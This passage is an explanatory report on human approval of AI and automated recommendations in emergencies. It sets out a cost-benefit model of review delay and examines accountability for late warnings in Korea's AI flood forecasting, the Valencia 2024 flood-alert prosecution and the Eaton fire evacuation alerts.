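# Human approval of AI recommendations in urgent public decisions, and who answers for delay

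## How an AI recommendation reaches a decision, and what waiting costs

In human approval of AI recommendations, software proposes an action and a person with the power to order it decides whether it goes ahead. Public bodies use this arrangement for flood warnings, evacuations, emergency dispatch and other urgent decisions. The person is there to catch the software's mistakes, but checking takes time. When an evacuation order comes an hour late, somebody has to answer for the delay, whether the official who hesitated, the agency that wrote the procedure or perhaps the firm that built the software.

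Much of the evidence about late decisions comes from emergencies in which no AI took part. Courts, auditors and voters judged slow officials long before flood control rooms used neural networks, and an official who receives a computer's recommendation today may follow the same procedures as one who used to get a phone call from a hydrologist.

A *recommendation* is an action that a system or adviser proposes to the person or body with the power to order it. At the *approval step*, that person or body must accept, change, reject or postpone the recommendation. *Decision time* is the time from the recommendation's arrival to the order that follows.

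### From river gauge to front door

In South Korea's river flood service, gauges at 673 stations report water levels every minute. Every ten minutes, a neural network trained on past and current readings predicts water levels at 223 points on the country's rivers. When a predicted level looks dangerous, the software issues a risk signal.

Accounts differ on who then issues the warning. In Asia Business Daily's *This Year’s 170 Flood Warnings a Record High*, a report on the 2024 season, forecasters verify the data and then issue it. *The Future of Flood Forecasting* (2025), an article from the WMO, the UN's weather agency, describes a system that alerts authorities and the public once a forecast passes a preset threshold, and mentions no forecaster. The two may be describing different messages. The difference matters because in the newspaper's version a forecaster decides when to warn and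 can be late, while in the WMO's version that decision belongs to whoever set the threshold, possibly years earlier.

The Ministry of Environment, which ran the service, said that getting from water-level analysis to a warning used to take about 30 minutes and now takes about 10. The ministry's figures combine analysis and checking, so they don't give a separate time for the forecaster's check. The ministry also credited the software with a record 170 warnings, up from 96 the year before. But it had raised the number of warning points from 75 to 223 that same summer, so the count would probably have risen without the software.

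Forecasters assess the river and issue warnings, but a mayor or local emergency manager decides whether people should leave their homes. The Korean service passed its information to local governments 8,651 times that season by fax, text and voice message, and officials also phoned the deputy heads of local governments. The criminal inquiry into the Valencia flood alert of October 2024 concerns a delay at the local stage.

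Bernfeld (2020), in *Obstacles to timely emergency messaging for acute incidents*, asked 15 American emergency managers what delays a warning once it reaches them, though not about AI specifically. In all 13 interviews (three managers shared one), managers named the time they need to validate the threat. They also commonly cited too little training, colleagues who could not be reached and a lack of discretion to decide. One manager described a night-time alert in 15 steps. A commander in the field radios a dispatcher, who fetches a supervisor, who rings the city's emergency manager at home. That manager can send automated calls within the city, but the city is not an *alerting authority*, a public body legally entitled to send official warnings, for the federal system that reaches every mobile phone in an area. So the city's emergency manager rings the county's dispatcher, who transfers the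 call to the county's manager on duty, who types the message in again. The phone alert goes out at step 14. One manager estimated that writing a message of under 90 characters with all the necessary content took six minutes on average (the limit has since risen to 360).

*A Guide to Public Alerts and Warnings for Dam and Levee Emergencies* (Mileti and Sorensen, 2015), written for the US Army Corps of Engineers, divides the time before people protect themselves into three parts: warning delay, which ends when an official issues the first alert; diffusion, while the alert spreads; and the time people take to start protecting themselves after they hear it. People seldom act at once, and first look for confirmation and call relatives. To shorten the delay that officials control, the guide recommends written triggers, a clear assignment of the job to people with legal authority to issue alerts,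 and as few people as possible in the decision.

The same two researchers, Sorensen and Mileti, later examined a real evacuation, again without AI, in *Warning Issuance, Diffusion and Public Protective Action Initiation* (2018). In February 2017 engineers feared that the emergency spillway at Oroville Dam in California would fail, and three counties told residents to leave, but the flood never came. The researchers split the officials' delay into time to decide and time to carry the decision out, and found that missing hazard maps and a lack of pre-written messages had lengthened it. Modern alerting technology then spread the warning more slowly than some researchers and emergency managers had expected, and fewer residents complied than the two researchers expected, even close to the dam. Warning and evacuating people takes up part of the time before a flood arrives, so if the water is an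 hour away and people need forty minutes to hear the alert and get out, an approver has only twenty minutes to decide.

### Four choices and three arrangements

The person at the approval step can approve a recommendation, reject it, change it or postpone the decision. In a flood, changing it might mean warning fewer streets, or telling people to climb to an upper floor because the roads are already under water. Postponing means waiting for the next forecast, or for a colleague to go and look at the river. A delay makes blame harder to assign later, because the manager has neither approved nor rejected the recommendation, yet after an hour the effect can be the same as a rejection.

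Officials use this freedom. In an American survey that Bernfeld quotes, 60 percent of emergency managers said they always warn the public after the National Weather Service first issues a tornado warning. The other 40 percent sometimes hold back. But 67 percent said they would warn before the Weather Service did, so discretion also leads to earlier warnings.

How much a delay matters depends on what happens when the person does nothing, and there are three arrangements:

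- **A person must approve.** Without a yes, nothing goes out. An official who is asleep has in effect stopped the warning.
- **A person may veto.** The action takes effect at the end of a fixed period, the *veto window*, unless someone stops it. The same sleeping official has now let the warning through.
- **No person intervenes.** Software acts as soon as a reading passes a threshold. The Ministry of the Interior and Safety's *Flood Early Warning System* describes Korean sirens that start by themselves at set levels of rainfall, and automatic earthquake alerts work on the same principle because the shaking arrives within seconds.

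People still decide in the automatic arrangement, but earlier. Whoever chose the rainfall level gave *pre-authorisation*, which is approval in advance for the action to follow once rainfall reaches that level.

### Doing the job, paying for it, explaining it

"Responsible" can mean several things, and each can apply to a different party. It can mean having the job of checking the forecast and sending the message. It can mean being legally liable, and so having to pay damages or go to prison. It can also mean having a duty to explain oneself, which an official may owe to an inspector, a parliament or the bereaved even when no court could convict anyone. For example, a forecaster may have the job, the state may pay the damages and a minister may have to explain.

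The Osong disaster in South Korea, another case without AI, shows how widely liability can spread. In July 2023 a river levee in Cheongju gave way and flooded an underpass, killing 14 people. Segye Ilbo's *지하차도 참사 책임자들에 ‘금고 2년’*, a Korean newspaper report, counts 45 defendants, including two companies and the city's mayor. Prosecutors blamed the deaths on complacency among both agency heads and working-level staff. The accused also include contractors who had cut through the levee for a bridge project, and one site manager is serving six years. By 9 September 2026, more than three years after the flood, courts had ruled on only 11 of the 45.

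Using software adds possible defendants without necessarily relieving anyone of liability. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI output where errors are costly, assumes that accountability for errors stays with the human reviewers or the organisation that uses the system, so a reviewer cannot escape it by blaming the machine. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described a similar arrangement in industrial plants. The "classic" approach automated the process and left the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, which are the main work of a flood service. Bainbridge argued that automation can enlarge the problems with human operators instead of removing them.

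### Automation bias and under-response

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it, or to miss what the system does not report. It can lead a reviewer to act needlessly or to fail to act when action is needed. A forecaster makes an error of acceptance by issuing a flood warning based on a broken gauge when a camera on the next screen shows a calm river. If the river is rising and the forecaster does nothing because no signal has appeared, that is an error of omission.

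*Under-response* is ignoring a correct alarm or delaying action on it. Mileti and Sorensen write that when a flood starts upstream, decision makers may put off warning the town below because no rain is falling there.

Reducing either faulty approvals or delays tends to increase the other. If reviewers are trained to distrust the software, some correct alarms will wait for a second opinion, and if they are pressed to be quick, they will approve more faulty ones. This raises the question of how long a check can take before the delay does more harm than the mistakes it catches would have done.

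### When a review is worth its delay

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* sets out an early version of the calculation. It uses expected values to choose between a person and a machine for detecting failures, based on each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the prior probability of a failure, and the gains and losses from right and wrong decisions. Adding time to that calculation gives a simple model of the approval step. The model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

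Let *p* be the chance that a recommendation is right. Acting at once on a right recommendation avoids a loss *L*, and acting on a wrong one causes a loss *C*. The reviewer stops a share *r* of the wrong recommendations and mistakenly stops a share *m* of the right ones. The review takes *d* minutes. Suppose the benefit of acting on a right recommendation falls evenly from *L* at the start to zero at *T* minutes, after which action is useless.

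Acting at once is then worth, on average,

$$pL-(1-p)C$$

With a review, a right recommendation survives with probability 1−*m* and has lost the fraction *d*/*T* of its value by the time it takes effect, while a wrong one slips through with probability 1−*r*:

$$p(1-m)L\left(1-\frac{d}{T}\right)-(1-p)(1-r)C$$

Subtract one from the other and the review pays, compared with acting at once, when

$$(1-p)\,rC \;>\; pL\left(m+(1-m)\frac{d}{T}\right)$$

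The left side is the loss the reviewer avoids by preventing needless actions. The right side is the loss the review causes by stopping some correct recommendations and delaying the rest.

Suppose a warning has a 20 percent chance of being right (*p* = 0.2) and the loss is twenty times the cost of a false alarm (*L* = 20, *C* = 1). The reviewer catches half the wrong recommendations and stops 5 percent of the right ones (*r* = 0.5, *m* = 0.05), and there is an hour to act (*T* = 60). The left side is 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.4. The right side is 4 × (0.05 + 0.95*d*/60), or 0.2 plus about 0.063 for every minute of review. The two sides are equal at about 3.2 minutes, so any longer check does more harm than good, even though four out of five of these warnings are false.

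Changing only *p* gives very different answers:

| Chance the recommendation is right | Act at once | Review for ten minutes | Ignore it | Longest review that beats acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.58 | −0.17 | 0 | any length up to the hour |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0 | about 27 minutes |
| 0.2 | 3.20 | 2.77 | 0 | about 3.2 minutes |
| 0.6 | 11.60 | 9.30 | 0 | none |

By the formula, a ten-minute review at *p* = 0.02 is much better than acting on every signal, but ignoring the signals is better still. A reviewer who lets half of the false signals through causes more harm than acting on the rare true one prevents, and would have to catch about 68 percent of the false signals for a ten-minute review to be better than ignoring them all. At *p* = 0.6, even an instantaneous review is worse than acting on every signal, because stopping correct warnings by mistake does more harm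 than stopping false ones prevents. With these figures, that happens whenever *p* is above one third. The ten-minute review is the best of the three options only when *p* is between roughly 0.03 and 0.11.

The formula accounts for both human errors. A reviewer with complete automation bias approves everything, so *r* and *m* are zero and the review only adds delay. At *p* = 0.2, a ten-minute review causes a loss of 0.67. Under-response appears as a high *m* or a long *d*.

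### What the model leaves out

The benefit of acting seldom declines at a steady rate. The mining company OceanaGold uses rates suggested in 1999 for dam failures. Where the water destroys homes but leaves trees or wreckage to cling to, 15 percent of those exposed die if they have less than 15 minutes' warning, 4 percent with 15 to 60 minutes, and 3 percent with more than an hour. At those rates, a ten-minute review would not change the estimated deaths if it cut the warning from 50 minutes to 40, but would nearly quadruple them if it cut the warning from 20 minutes to 10.

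An agency also can't expect *r* to stay the same when it shortens *d*. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners who get less time per application after a promotion search less and grant more and weaker patents. If shortening the flood review halves *r* to 0.25 and the other figures stay the same, the 3.2 minutes fall to zero. But a more lenient reviewer should also stop fewer correct warnings, and if *m* halves too, about a minute and a half remains.

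Recommendations also arrive together. If twenty signals each need ten minutes of review, they make 200 minutes of work, and two forecasters have only 120 minutes between them in an hour. *Queue & AI* (2026), a paper on workflows in which people check AI drafts, counts the delay that checking one item causes for the others, and concludes that below a certain level of perceived risk a check is not worth making. In a storm over many rivers, a careful review for one valley can delay the decision for the next.

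The formula covers only stopping a recommendation or letting it pass. A reviewer can also narrow the warning to the streets that will flood, which lowers *C* without giving up much of *L*, or wait ten minutes for a new forecast, which may change *p* a lot. Both options make human review more valuable than the table suggests.

Of these omissions, public trust is the one practitioners and researchers disagree about most. If false alarms teach people to ignore the next warning, the true *C* is larger than the cost of one needless evacuation. Doubling *C* to 2 in the worked example raises the longest worthwhile review from 3.2 minutes to about nine and a half. A manager in the tornado survey held back, believing that too many warnings make people complacent. Mileti and Sorensen call the "cry wolf" effect a myth, especially when officials explain why the event did not happen, and add that belief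 in it has led managers to delay or withhold messages. Their guide deserves more weight because it rests on decades of disaster research, while the manager's view rests on personal experience. Still, Bernfeld's interviewees mentioned people who switch off alerts on their phones, and a household that has done that will miss the next warning even if it trusts the sender.

*L* and *C* are costs to the public, but the person who must approve the recommendation also faces personal risks. The managers Bernfeld interviewed said that an official who sends an alert can face harm to their career or reputation, public anger, psychological harm from criticism, and even death threats. Waiting for one more gauge reading postpones these risks for the official but leaves people downstream with less warning time.

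## The Valencia flood alert of October 2024 and the criminal inquiry

On 29 October 2024 a storm known in Spain as the *dana*, its meteorological term, flooded the province of Valencia. The regional government's alert reached mobile phones at 20:11, after the Poyo ravine had overflowed into the towns south of the city. Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, a judge in Catarroja, one of those towns, has spent about two years investigating whether the delay was a crime. By December 2026 she had counted 234 dead in the province.

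The officials that day had weather warnings, messages from the river basin authority, calls from residents and their own draft of an alert, but no AI recommendation. Even so, the phone alert worked like many AI systems with a human reviewer, because it could not go out until a person approved it. Spanish judges have had to decide who that person was and which deaths earlier approval would have prevented.

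### 29 October, hour by hour

Some times in the table are better supported than others. Eva Sanz, the mayor of Benetússer, where eleven people died, gave hers to the judge as a witness, according to RTVE's *La alcaldesa de Benetússer asegura que "si el Es-Alert hubiera llegado antes* (2026) and Europa Press' *La alcaldesa de Benetússer afirma a la jueza de la dana*. Others come from the regional emergency agency's own records and appear in Europa Press' *La jueza pide al CCE que remita las grabaciones de llamadas*. The weakest are those that Sánchez Serna, an MP from a rival party, put to the former regional interior minister, Salomé Pradas, at a parliamentary inquiry. She declined to answer him, according to the published record of the Congreso de los Diputados (2025), Spain's lower house.

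| Time | Event | Who gives the time |
|---|---|---|
| 7:45 | Orange weather warning reaches Benetússer | Mayor |
| 10:00 | Red weather warning | Mayor |
| 11:45 | Alert for the river Magro | MP |
| About 12:00 | Regional coordination centre tells towns to keep people away from rivers and ravines | Mayor |
| 12:11 | Caller in Turís reports floodwater and a wall fallen on a car | Agency records |
| 12:20 | Alert for the Poyo ravine | MP |
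| 12:52 | Pradas rings the regional president, Carlos Mazón, who does not answer | MP |
| 16:00 to 18:45 | River-basin authority sends 18 emails about the Poyo | MP |
| 17:18 | Agency phones towns below the Forata dam about an imminent release into the Magro | Agency records |
| 18:34 | Agency phones the same towns to call them to an online meeting | Agency records |
| About 19:30 | Water enters Benetússer | Mayor |
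| 19:50 | Mayor asks her press office to tell residents to stay indoors, but the lines fail | Mayor |
| 20:11 | Phone alert | Undisputed |

Residents inland were calling the emergency number 112 eight hours before the alert, and the water reached Benetússer about 40 minutes before it. By 20:11 the mayor's street was under a metre and a half of water. It wasn't raining in Benetússer, and the town hall had been watching for heavy rain, not a flood. Its emergency plan covered flooding from the river Turia but not from the Poyo.

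The officials in charge met in the Cecopi, which coordinates the different administrations in an emergency. Infobae's *La jueza de la dana asegura que Pradas y Argüeso podrían haber* (2026) describes an order of 13 October 2026 in which Judge Ruiz Tobarra said the officials had convened the Cecopi "abnormally late". At some point that evening, a draft alert, number 706, included an instruction to stay at home. The alert that went out only advised people to avoid travelling. The judge obtained the first discarded draft in December 2025, and she still does not know why the officials changed the text.

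While they were discussing what to order, Mazón's chief of staff, José Manuel Cuenca, was messaging Pradas. "Salo, de confinar nada", he wrote (roughly, "Salo, no confining anyone"). In another message, which an MP read out in parliament, he called it outrageous to confine a whole province. Infobae's overview of the case two years on reports his defence that these were comments, not binding orders.

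In the terms of the previous section, the draft was a recommendation and Pradas had to approve it. Ruiz Tobarra blames the delay largely on the text, on what she calls absurd legal arguments about confinement, and on arguments about language. A pre-written message, which officials at Oroville Dam had lacked, might have avoided some of those arguments. By Sánchez Serna's account, Pradas told the judge that she first heard of the phone alert system from a technician at 20:00, eleven minutes before the alert went out.

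### Who had command

Spain's state weather agency, Aemet, issues weather warnings, but the regional government was responsible for telling people what to do about a flood. Europa Press' *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios" de que las muertes* (2026) attributes this duty to a regional statute, Law 13/2010 on civil protection, and the region's special plan for flood risk. The plan grades emergencies by "situation". Situation 2 applies when local resources are no longer enough, and it puts the regional minister responsible for emergencies in sole command. On 29 October that was Pradas, the minister of justice and the interior. HeadTopics' *Jueza dana niega investigación contra alcalde de Aldaia por órdenes de confinamiento*, a machine-made summary of a later order and so a weak source, reports that situation 2 had been in force across the province for about an hour before 20:00.

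Pradas says in her defence that she shared the direction of the emergency. The judge rejects this "co-direction" and holds that Pradas had sole command. By the time Pradas realised this, the judge holds, her response was already late and mistaken. On this view, her ignorance of the rules is part of the accusation rather than an excuse.

Her deputy, Emilio Argüeso, ran the regional emergency agency, which convenes the Cecopi. He said he had no need to attend the meeting. Ruiz Tobarra found that hard to understand given his role, and thinks he said it to justify having done little or nothing.

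The president enters the chain of command only if he declares a catastrophic emergency, which transfers command from the minister to the regional government as a whole. Mazón never declared one.

### Why the high court would not investigate the president

Ruiz Tobarra could not investigate Mazón because he was still a member of the regional parliament, and only the region's high court can investigate members. On 24 February 2026 she asked that court to investigate him for manslaughter, negligent injury and failure to provide assistance. Mazón had spent four hours in a Valencia restaurant with a journalist on the afternoon of the flood. The court's five judges refused unanimously on 16 March and rejected appeals from victims' associations on 27 April, as El País' *El Tribunal Superior valenciano confirma su decisión de no investigar a Mazón* (2026) reported.

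People usually commit manslaughter by doing something, but Mazón's alleged offence was doing nothing. Spanish criminal law treats a failure to prevent a death as causing it only if the person held a *guarantor position*, meaning a specific legal duty to prevent that harm. A lifeguard on shift has such a duty towards the swimmers, while a sunbather who happens to be a good swimmer does not. (The sunbather may still commit the lesser offence of failing to help.)

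The court found that Mazón had no such duty. *El TSJCV confirma su decisión de no investigar a Mazón* (Plaza, 2026) quotes the judges as saying that Spanish law does not impose criminal liability for holding an office. They refused to pass responsibility up the hierarchy or to treat bad management, however unbearable, as a crime. Only the minister had command in situation 2. Ara's *The Valencian High Court rejects indicting Mazón* adds that the judges relied on Supreme Court rulings of July 2025, which had dismissed complaints against the Spanish prime minister and other ministers over the same floods.

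But Mazón could have taken command by declaring a catastrophe. The judges answered that the declaration is a discretionary power, and that a president does not commit a crime by choosing an option that later looks inadequate. (American immunity rules protect discretionary decisions on similar grounds, though mostly against claims for damages.) Together, the two findings mean that a president who declares nothing risks less in a criminal court than one who takes charge and does it badly, because declaring a catastrophe gives the president the legal duty. The court's reading is defensible, since criminal law punishes people for breaking their own duties and not for holding a high position, but it gives the next president a reason not to take command.

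The remaining question was whether Cuenca's messages conveyed an order from Mazón. If Mazón had ordered Pradas through Cuenca, his chief of staff, not to confine people, he would have acted, and the absence of a duty to act would matter much less. The investigating judge inferred such an order from the two men's closeness, Cuenca's post and the possibly commanding tone of his texts. The high court called this inference plainly excessive, but noted that the judge was still gathering evidence on the point. An adviser can therefore press the person who approves a decision, and unless someone proves an order, that person answers for it alone.

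The judges said they had assessed Mazón's conduct in criminal terms, "not moral or political" ones, according to COPE's *El TSJCV rechaza investigación a Mazón por la dana* (2026). Spain in English's *Valencia court rejects trial for ex-regional leader over devastating 2024 floods* (2026) reports that he had already stepped down in November 2025 after mounting criticism.

The guarantor rule also protects people below the minister. Some parties to the case wanted the judge to investigate mayors too. In November 2026 she refused to open speculative inquiries into them, because they had held no guarantor position in the emergency either (Marco, 2026, *La jueza de la dana investiga la reunión fallida*).

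### The case against Pradas and Argüeso

Pradas and Argüeso have been suspects since the judge first summoned them in March 2025, according to La Marea's *La jueza rechaza citar como investigado a Mazón* (2025). The possible offences are manslaughter and injury by negligence. The judge's fullest account of what they did wrong is her order of 13 October 2026 on La Torre, an outlying district of the city of Valencia.

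The judge describes how people died in garages, at home, on foot and in cars, among them two people returning from work and a man with reduced mobility. She sees "clear indications" that Pradas and Argüeso could have prevented these deaths entirely if they had done what the civil protection rules and the flood plan required. She cites a red warning in force since the morning, the failure to send forest firefighters to watch the ravines, the late Cecopi meeting and the slow decisions that followed. She also objects that the alert did not warn people of the danger of going down to a garage or staying on the ground floor.

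The two suspects' main defence is that state agencies told them too little. Pradas and her party say there was an information blackout between 16:00 and 18:45 at the Júcar river-basin authority, the state body responsible for the rivers there. Sánchez Serna counts 18 emails about the Poyo in those hours. A court would need to know whether any of them reported a dangerous flow, and whether anyone with a say in the alert had read it. Crónica Económica reported that the judge turned down complaints against the authority's president and other staff for lack of evidence. That clears them of a crime so far, but it doesn't show that they passed on enough information.

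The mayors' evidence partly supports both sides. Lorena Silvent of Catarroja testified that 112 had sent her town hall weather warnings on 25 and 28 October, and that the town had activated its flood plan before the day of the disaster. Sanz, a few kilometres away, had heard about rain but nothing about a wave of water coming down the ravine. Juan Ramón Adsuara, the mayor of Alfafar and a member of Mazón's own party, said that 112 should have phoned him. These complaints concern the regional emergency services, whereas the suspects blame the state. Even if the river-basin authority was slow to warn the region, the region would still have to explain why it failed to warn the towns.

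The judge's best answer to the blackout defence is that the official had firefighters who could have watched the ravines but left them at their stations. This weakens her complaint that nobody told her the water was rising. On this view, the commander's duty includes finding out, and it began with the red warning that morning, long before anyone drafted an alert.

A judge in Santander reasoned in a similar way in December 2026, also in a case without AI. A resident had phoned 112 to say that a wooden footbridge was broken and that people would die on it. The operator told the local police and said the bridge needed marking off. The officer who took the message allegedly sent no patrol and told no one else who could act, and six young people died there the next day. La Voz de Galicia's *La instrucción de la tragedia de la pasarela de Santander acaba* (2026) reports that the judge dropped the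 case against the operator and is sending the officer for prosecution, along with five people involved in building or maintaining the bridge. The operator had no power to close the bridge, and passing on a clear recommendation was enough to clear her. The officer could have acted on it, so she must answer for the delay, at least until a trial court hears her side.

### Proving it death by death

According to the high court, a prosecutor must show that the omitted action would have prevented the deaths, so proving a breach of duty is not enough for manslaughter. When the alert was late, the prosecutor must show this separately for each victim, because an alert at 19:00 might have saved one person but not her neighbour.

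The test has two parts. Suppose that a person meets the water in a fatal place at time *t*, that an alert sent at time *a* takes *w* minutes to reach and convince them, and that they then need *s* minutes to get somewhere safe. The alert can save them only if

$$a + w + s < t$$

and only if doing what the message says would have taken them out of danger. For someone still upstairs and about to fetch the car, *s* is zero, because staying put is enough. For someone already in the garage, *s* is the time it takes to get out against the current.

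In Benetússer, the water arrived at about 19:30 and most of the victims died in garages. The alert at 20:11 was too late for anyone the water had already trapped, whatever its wording. In La Torre, the judge believes that a message telling people to climb to higher floors could have saved lives if it had gone out before 20:57. The actual alert went out 46 minutes before that, so for some of the dead there the main fault was its wording, and a better message sent at the same time might have been soon enough.

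The table below shows how the second part of the test applies to the three messages, assuming people receive them in time and obey them.

| Where the person is | "Avoid travelling" (the alert sent) | "Stay at home" (the discarded draft) | "Go upstairs, keep out of garages" |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home, about to drive off | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Upstairs, about to move the car out of the garage | Unclear, as few people would call that travelling | Helps | Helps |
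| At home on the ground floor | No help | May do harm | Helps |
| On the ground floor and unable to climb | No help | May do harm | Helps only if someone comes |

Ruiz Tobarra has made both of the points in the middle column. In October she wrote that the draft could have stopped people in La Torre from going down to a garage or out into the street. *La jueza de la dana dice que faltaron "alertas y comunicaciones precisas"* (Marco, 2026) reports that in a November order she called confinement the wrong measure for ground floors and garages. The two statements are compatible, since they concern people in different places, but they weaken the account that Cuenca talked Pradas out of a text that would have saved everyone. A defence lawyer will surely quote the November order.

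Mazón's lawyers relied on this difficulty. They argued that any delay by him could count only from 20:00, which left eleven minutes to explain. They also went through 42 deaths one by one and said that in most of them, sending the alert sooner would have made no difference because it did not tell people to climb to upper floors.

The judge reasoned that if the alert was no better than silence, the fault lay with Pradas, the minister who authorised it. El Periódico's *La jueza de la dana cree que la "tesis exculpatoria" de Mazón* quotes her as saying that a thesis meant to clear Mazón incriminates Pradas. She also found it incomprehensible that the officials had not used other means to warn people earlier in the day.

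Her reply is good but limited. To argue that the delay did not cause a death, Mazón's lawyers have to blame the wording, which Pradas approved. But a useless message does not prove that a useful one would have worked. Some people might have ignored it, as some residents did at Oroville. In Benetússer the electricity had begun to fail at around 19:00, and some phone lines were down before 20:00. A trial court would want evidence that each of the 42 had a working phone, would have believed a message about floods on a dry evening, and had somewhere to climb to.

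The judge, Ruiz Tobarra, has refused to count one man as a victim for lack of a causal link. He fell down his stairs in l'Alcúdia during a power cut on the morning of 30 October and hit his head. Floodwater stopped the ambulance from reaching the nearest large hospital, and he died on 5 November. His family asked for him to be counted as a victim. Europa Press' *La jueza de la dana deniega la condición de víctima* reports that Ruiz Tobarra issued an order refusing the request because the chain of events began with a power cut. She is still considering six other deaths.

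### Where the inquiry stands

No one has gone to trial. On 14 September 2026, with the prosecutors' support, the judge extended the investigation by six months from 30 October, to the end of April 2027, and she may order further steps after that. On 2 December she was still hearing witnesses, including the mayors of Benetússer and Alfafar, and Pradas and Argüeso were still the only suspects. She was also trying to recover Cuenca's WhatsApp messages and had asked for recordings of the calls to the towns below the Forata dam.

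In June the provincial court let Mazón take part in the proceedings, against the investigating judge's wishes, as Ara's *The Valencia Court rules in favor of Mazón and accepts his involvement* (2026) reported. The judge withdrew her summons to him as a witness, citing the right of a person in his position to stay silent, according to Diari València's *Catarroja Judge Revokes Carlos Mazón's Summons as Witness*. Separately, the Socialists have accused him before the Supreme Court of giving false testimony to the parliamentary inquiry. Pellicer Terol (2026), in *El Supremo recaba el auto del TSJCV sobre Mazón antes de decidir*, wrote in October that the court was still deciding whether it had jurisdiction over the complaint.

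The criminal case has made it harder to get a public explanation. Pradas gave the parliamentary inquiry a written statement and, on her lawyers' advice, answered none of its questions. She was entitled to refuse, but the person who knows most about why the alert was late has a strong legal reason not to discuss it. Bereaved families who want an account of the evening may have to wait for a trial that might never take place.

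If a court convicts an official, the public may have to pay the damages. Article 121 of the Spanish Penal Code makes public bodies subsidiarily liable, meaning they pay if the convicted person cannot. The regional government's lawyers asked to join the case on that basis in April 2025, but TodoAlicante (2025) reported that the judge refused because nobody had yet made a civil claim against the region.

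### A second late alert and a replayed forecast

After two years of investigation, the next alert was still not prompt. In September 2026 heavy rain again flooded streets and ground floors in Valencia, cut metro lines and closed the airport. The phone alert came afterwards, at 22:08 (Cerrada, 2026, *Valencia vuelve a inundarse y el ES-Alert llega*). By then Mazón and Pradas had both left office, and everyone in the emergency service knew about the criminal case. One storm can't show whether fear of prosecution makes officials act faster or take more care over the wording, but it suggests that replacing the people who approve alerts is not enough to make them prompt.

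Better forecasting is the other obvious remedy. El Español's *Un gemelo digital hidrológico del Barranco del Poyo* describes PGTEC, a flood model of the Poyo basin that researchers at the Universitat Politècnica de València and ValgrAI, a regional AI research network, showed in November 2026. It combines two simulations. TETIS uses measured rain and weather forecasts to estimate how much water each stretch of the ravine will carry over the next 48 hours. HIDRIS then calculates where any overflow would spread, how deep and fast it would be, and which buildings it would reach. A TETIS run takes a minute or two, so an emergency manager can test what would happen if the storm were stronger or hit another valley. The AI in the package is a separate component, WATER4CAST, which is meant to improve weather forecasts and anticipate droughts.

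At the demonstration, the team ran the model on the rainfall of 29 October 2024. The newspaper asked in its headline whether anyone could have avoided the tragedy, but a replay like this can give only part of the answer.

The result depends on which rainfall data the researchers used. If they used the whole day's gauge readings, the simulation tests only whether TETIS correctly converts rain into floodwater. An official at 16:00 had only the rainfall recorded by then and a forecast of the rest, which may have been wrong about where the storm would stall. A fair replay would give the model only the data available at each hour and report when it first showed water in Benetússer. El Español does not give that time. The test would also be easier to pass if the developers had adjusted the model to fit the 2024 flood.

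A single disaster also cannot show how often the model raises false alarms. Suppose the model would have flagged the Poyo ravine in 20 past storms and the ravine overflowed in one of them. A warning would then have a 5 percent chance of being right, and with the invented figures of the previous section, a check of up to 27 minutes would be better than acting at once. If the model would have flagged only five storms, including the one overflow, the chance would be 20 percent, and a check longer than about three minutes would be worse than acting at once. To know which case applies, the team would have to run the model on past storms in which the ravine did not overflow.

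A working model would have helped with the problem Sanz described, because it could have shown water from the Poyo in a town whose own plan didn't expect any. It would have done much less to resolve an argument over confinement. On the judge's account, the officials already had enough information to act on by the morning, and a clearer map would have reached the same late meeting and a minister who did not know she was in command.

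In court, a replay could not prove anything about Pradas's state of mind, because nobody can neglect a forecast that did not exist at the time. It could help establish causation if HIDRIS can reconstruct when the water reached a particular garage and how deep it was. That would give an estimate of *t* for the people who died there, and so of the latest time an alert could have saved them. Defence experts would dispute the estimate, and should, because an error of fifteen minutes could change who counts as a victim of the delay.

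The model would matter more in a future case. If the regional control room runs PGTEC during the next storm and keeps its output, investigators will be able to see what was on the screen and when, and a minister will find it much harder to claim that nobody told them about the ravine.

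## Late evacuation alerts in Los Angeles, Kerr County and Honolulu

A late alert was also a central issue in three American emergencies: a wildfire in Los Angeles County in January 2025, a river flood in Kerr County, Texas, that July, and a flood on the Hawaiian island of Oahu in March 2026. People who wanted an explanation mostly looked to auditors, consultants, legislators and a city council, whereas the families in Valencia have a criminal judge.

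No software recommended evacuation to the officials in charge in any of the three places, but a satellite over Los Angeles and a stream gauge on Oahu recorded the danger hours before anyone ordered people to leave.

### A proposal before the Eaton fire

The Eaton fire started at about 6:15 p.m. on 7 January 2025 in the mountains above Altadena, a community that Los Angeles County governs directly. It killed 19 people, 18 of them west of Lake Avenue in a historically Black neighbourhood.

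Nick Vaquero, an associate director of the county's Office of Emergency Management, spent that afternoon working beside weather service forecasters. At 4:31 p.m. he texted his director, Kevin McGowan, to ask whether he wanted to discuss alerts for the foothill communities along Interstate 210, including Altadena. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Officials considered warning Altadena before Eaton fire, but no alert was sent*, McGowan never answered the text. Vaquero said he raised the idea in person about an hour later and was told no.

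The county defends the refusal, saying that it reserves phone alerts for a "specific life-safety incident" in which people must act immediately, and that a forecast of high wind did not qualify. It also said that an early alert might confuse people who were later ordered to leave, and that residents had heard fire-weather warnings for days. The county applied its rule consistently, but no forecast could have met that test, so whoever wrote the rule had in effect turned Vaquero down in advance. Other officials have read their powers more broadly. Mark Ghilarducci, a former state emergency director, sent a similar alert to much of Southern California in 2017, though he warned that people start to ignore frequent alerts.

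Nobody can say whether the alert would have saved lives. Vaquero's best argument is that people would have received it before they went to bed and before phone masts failed.

### Who could propose, approve and send

Once the Eaton Fire was burning, issuing an evacuation alert required several people. The consulting firm Citygate traced how they were involved for the county fire department in Los Angeles County's *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026).

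| Step | Who could take it | What happened for west Altadena |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Fire crews, sheriff's deputies, emergency management staff | Field staff recall a suggestion shortly before midnight, but commanders do not |
| Confirm | Crews on the ground, because high winds had grounded all aircraft at 6:45 p.m. | A crew reported at 2:18 a.m. that the fire was moving west |
| Approve | Incident command, which the county fire department ran jointly with other agencies | Commanders had chosen the zones by about 3:00 a.m. |
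| Send | The Office of Emergency Management | Staff sent the orders at 3:25 a.m. |

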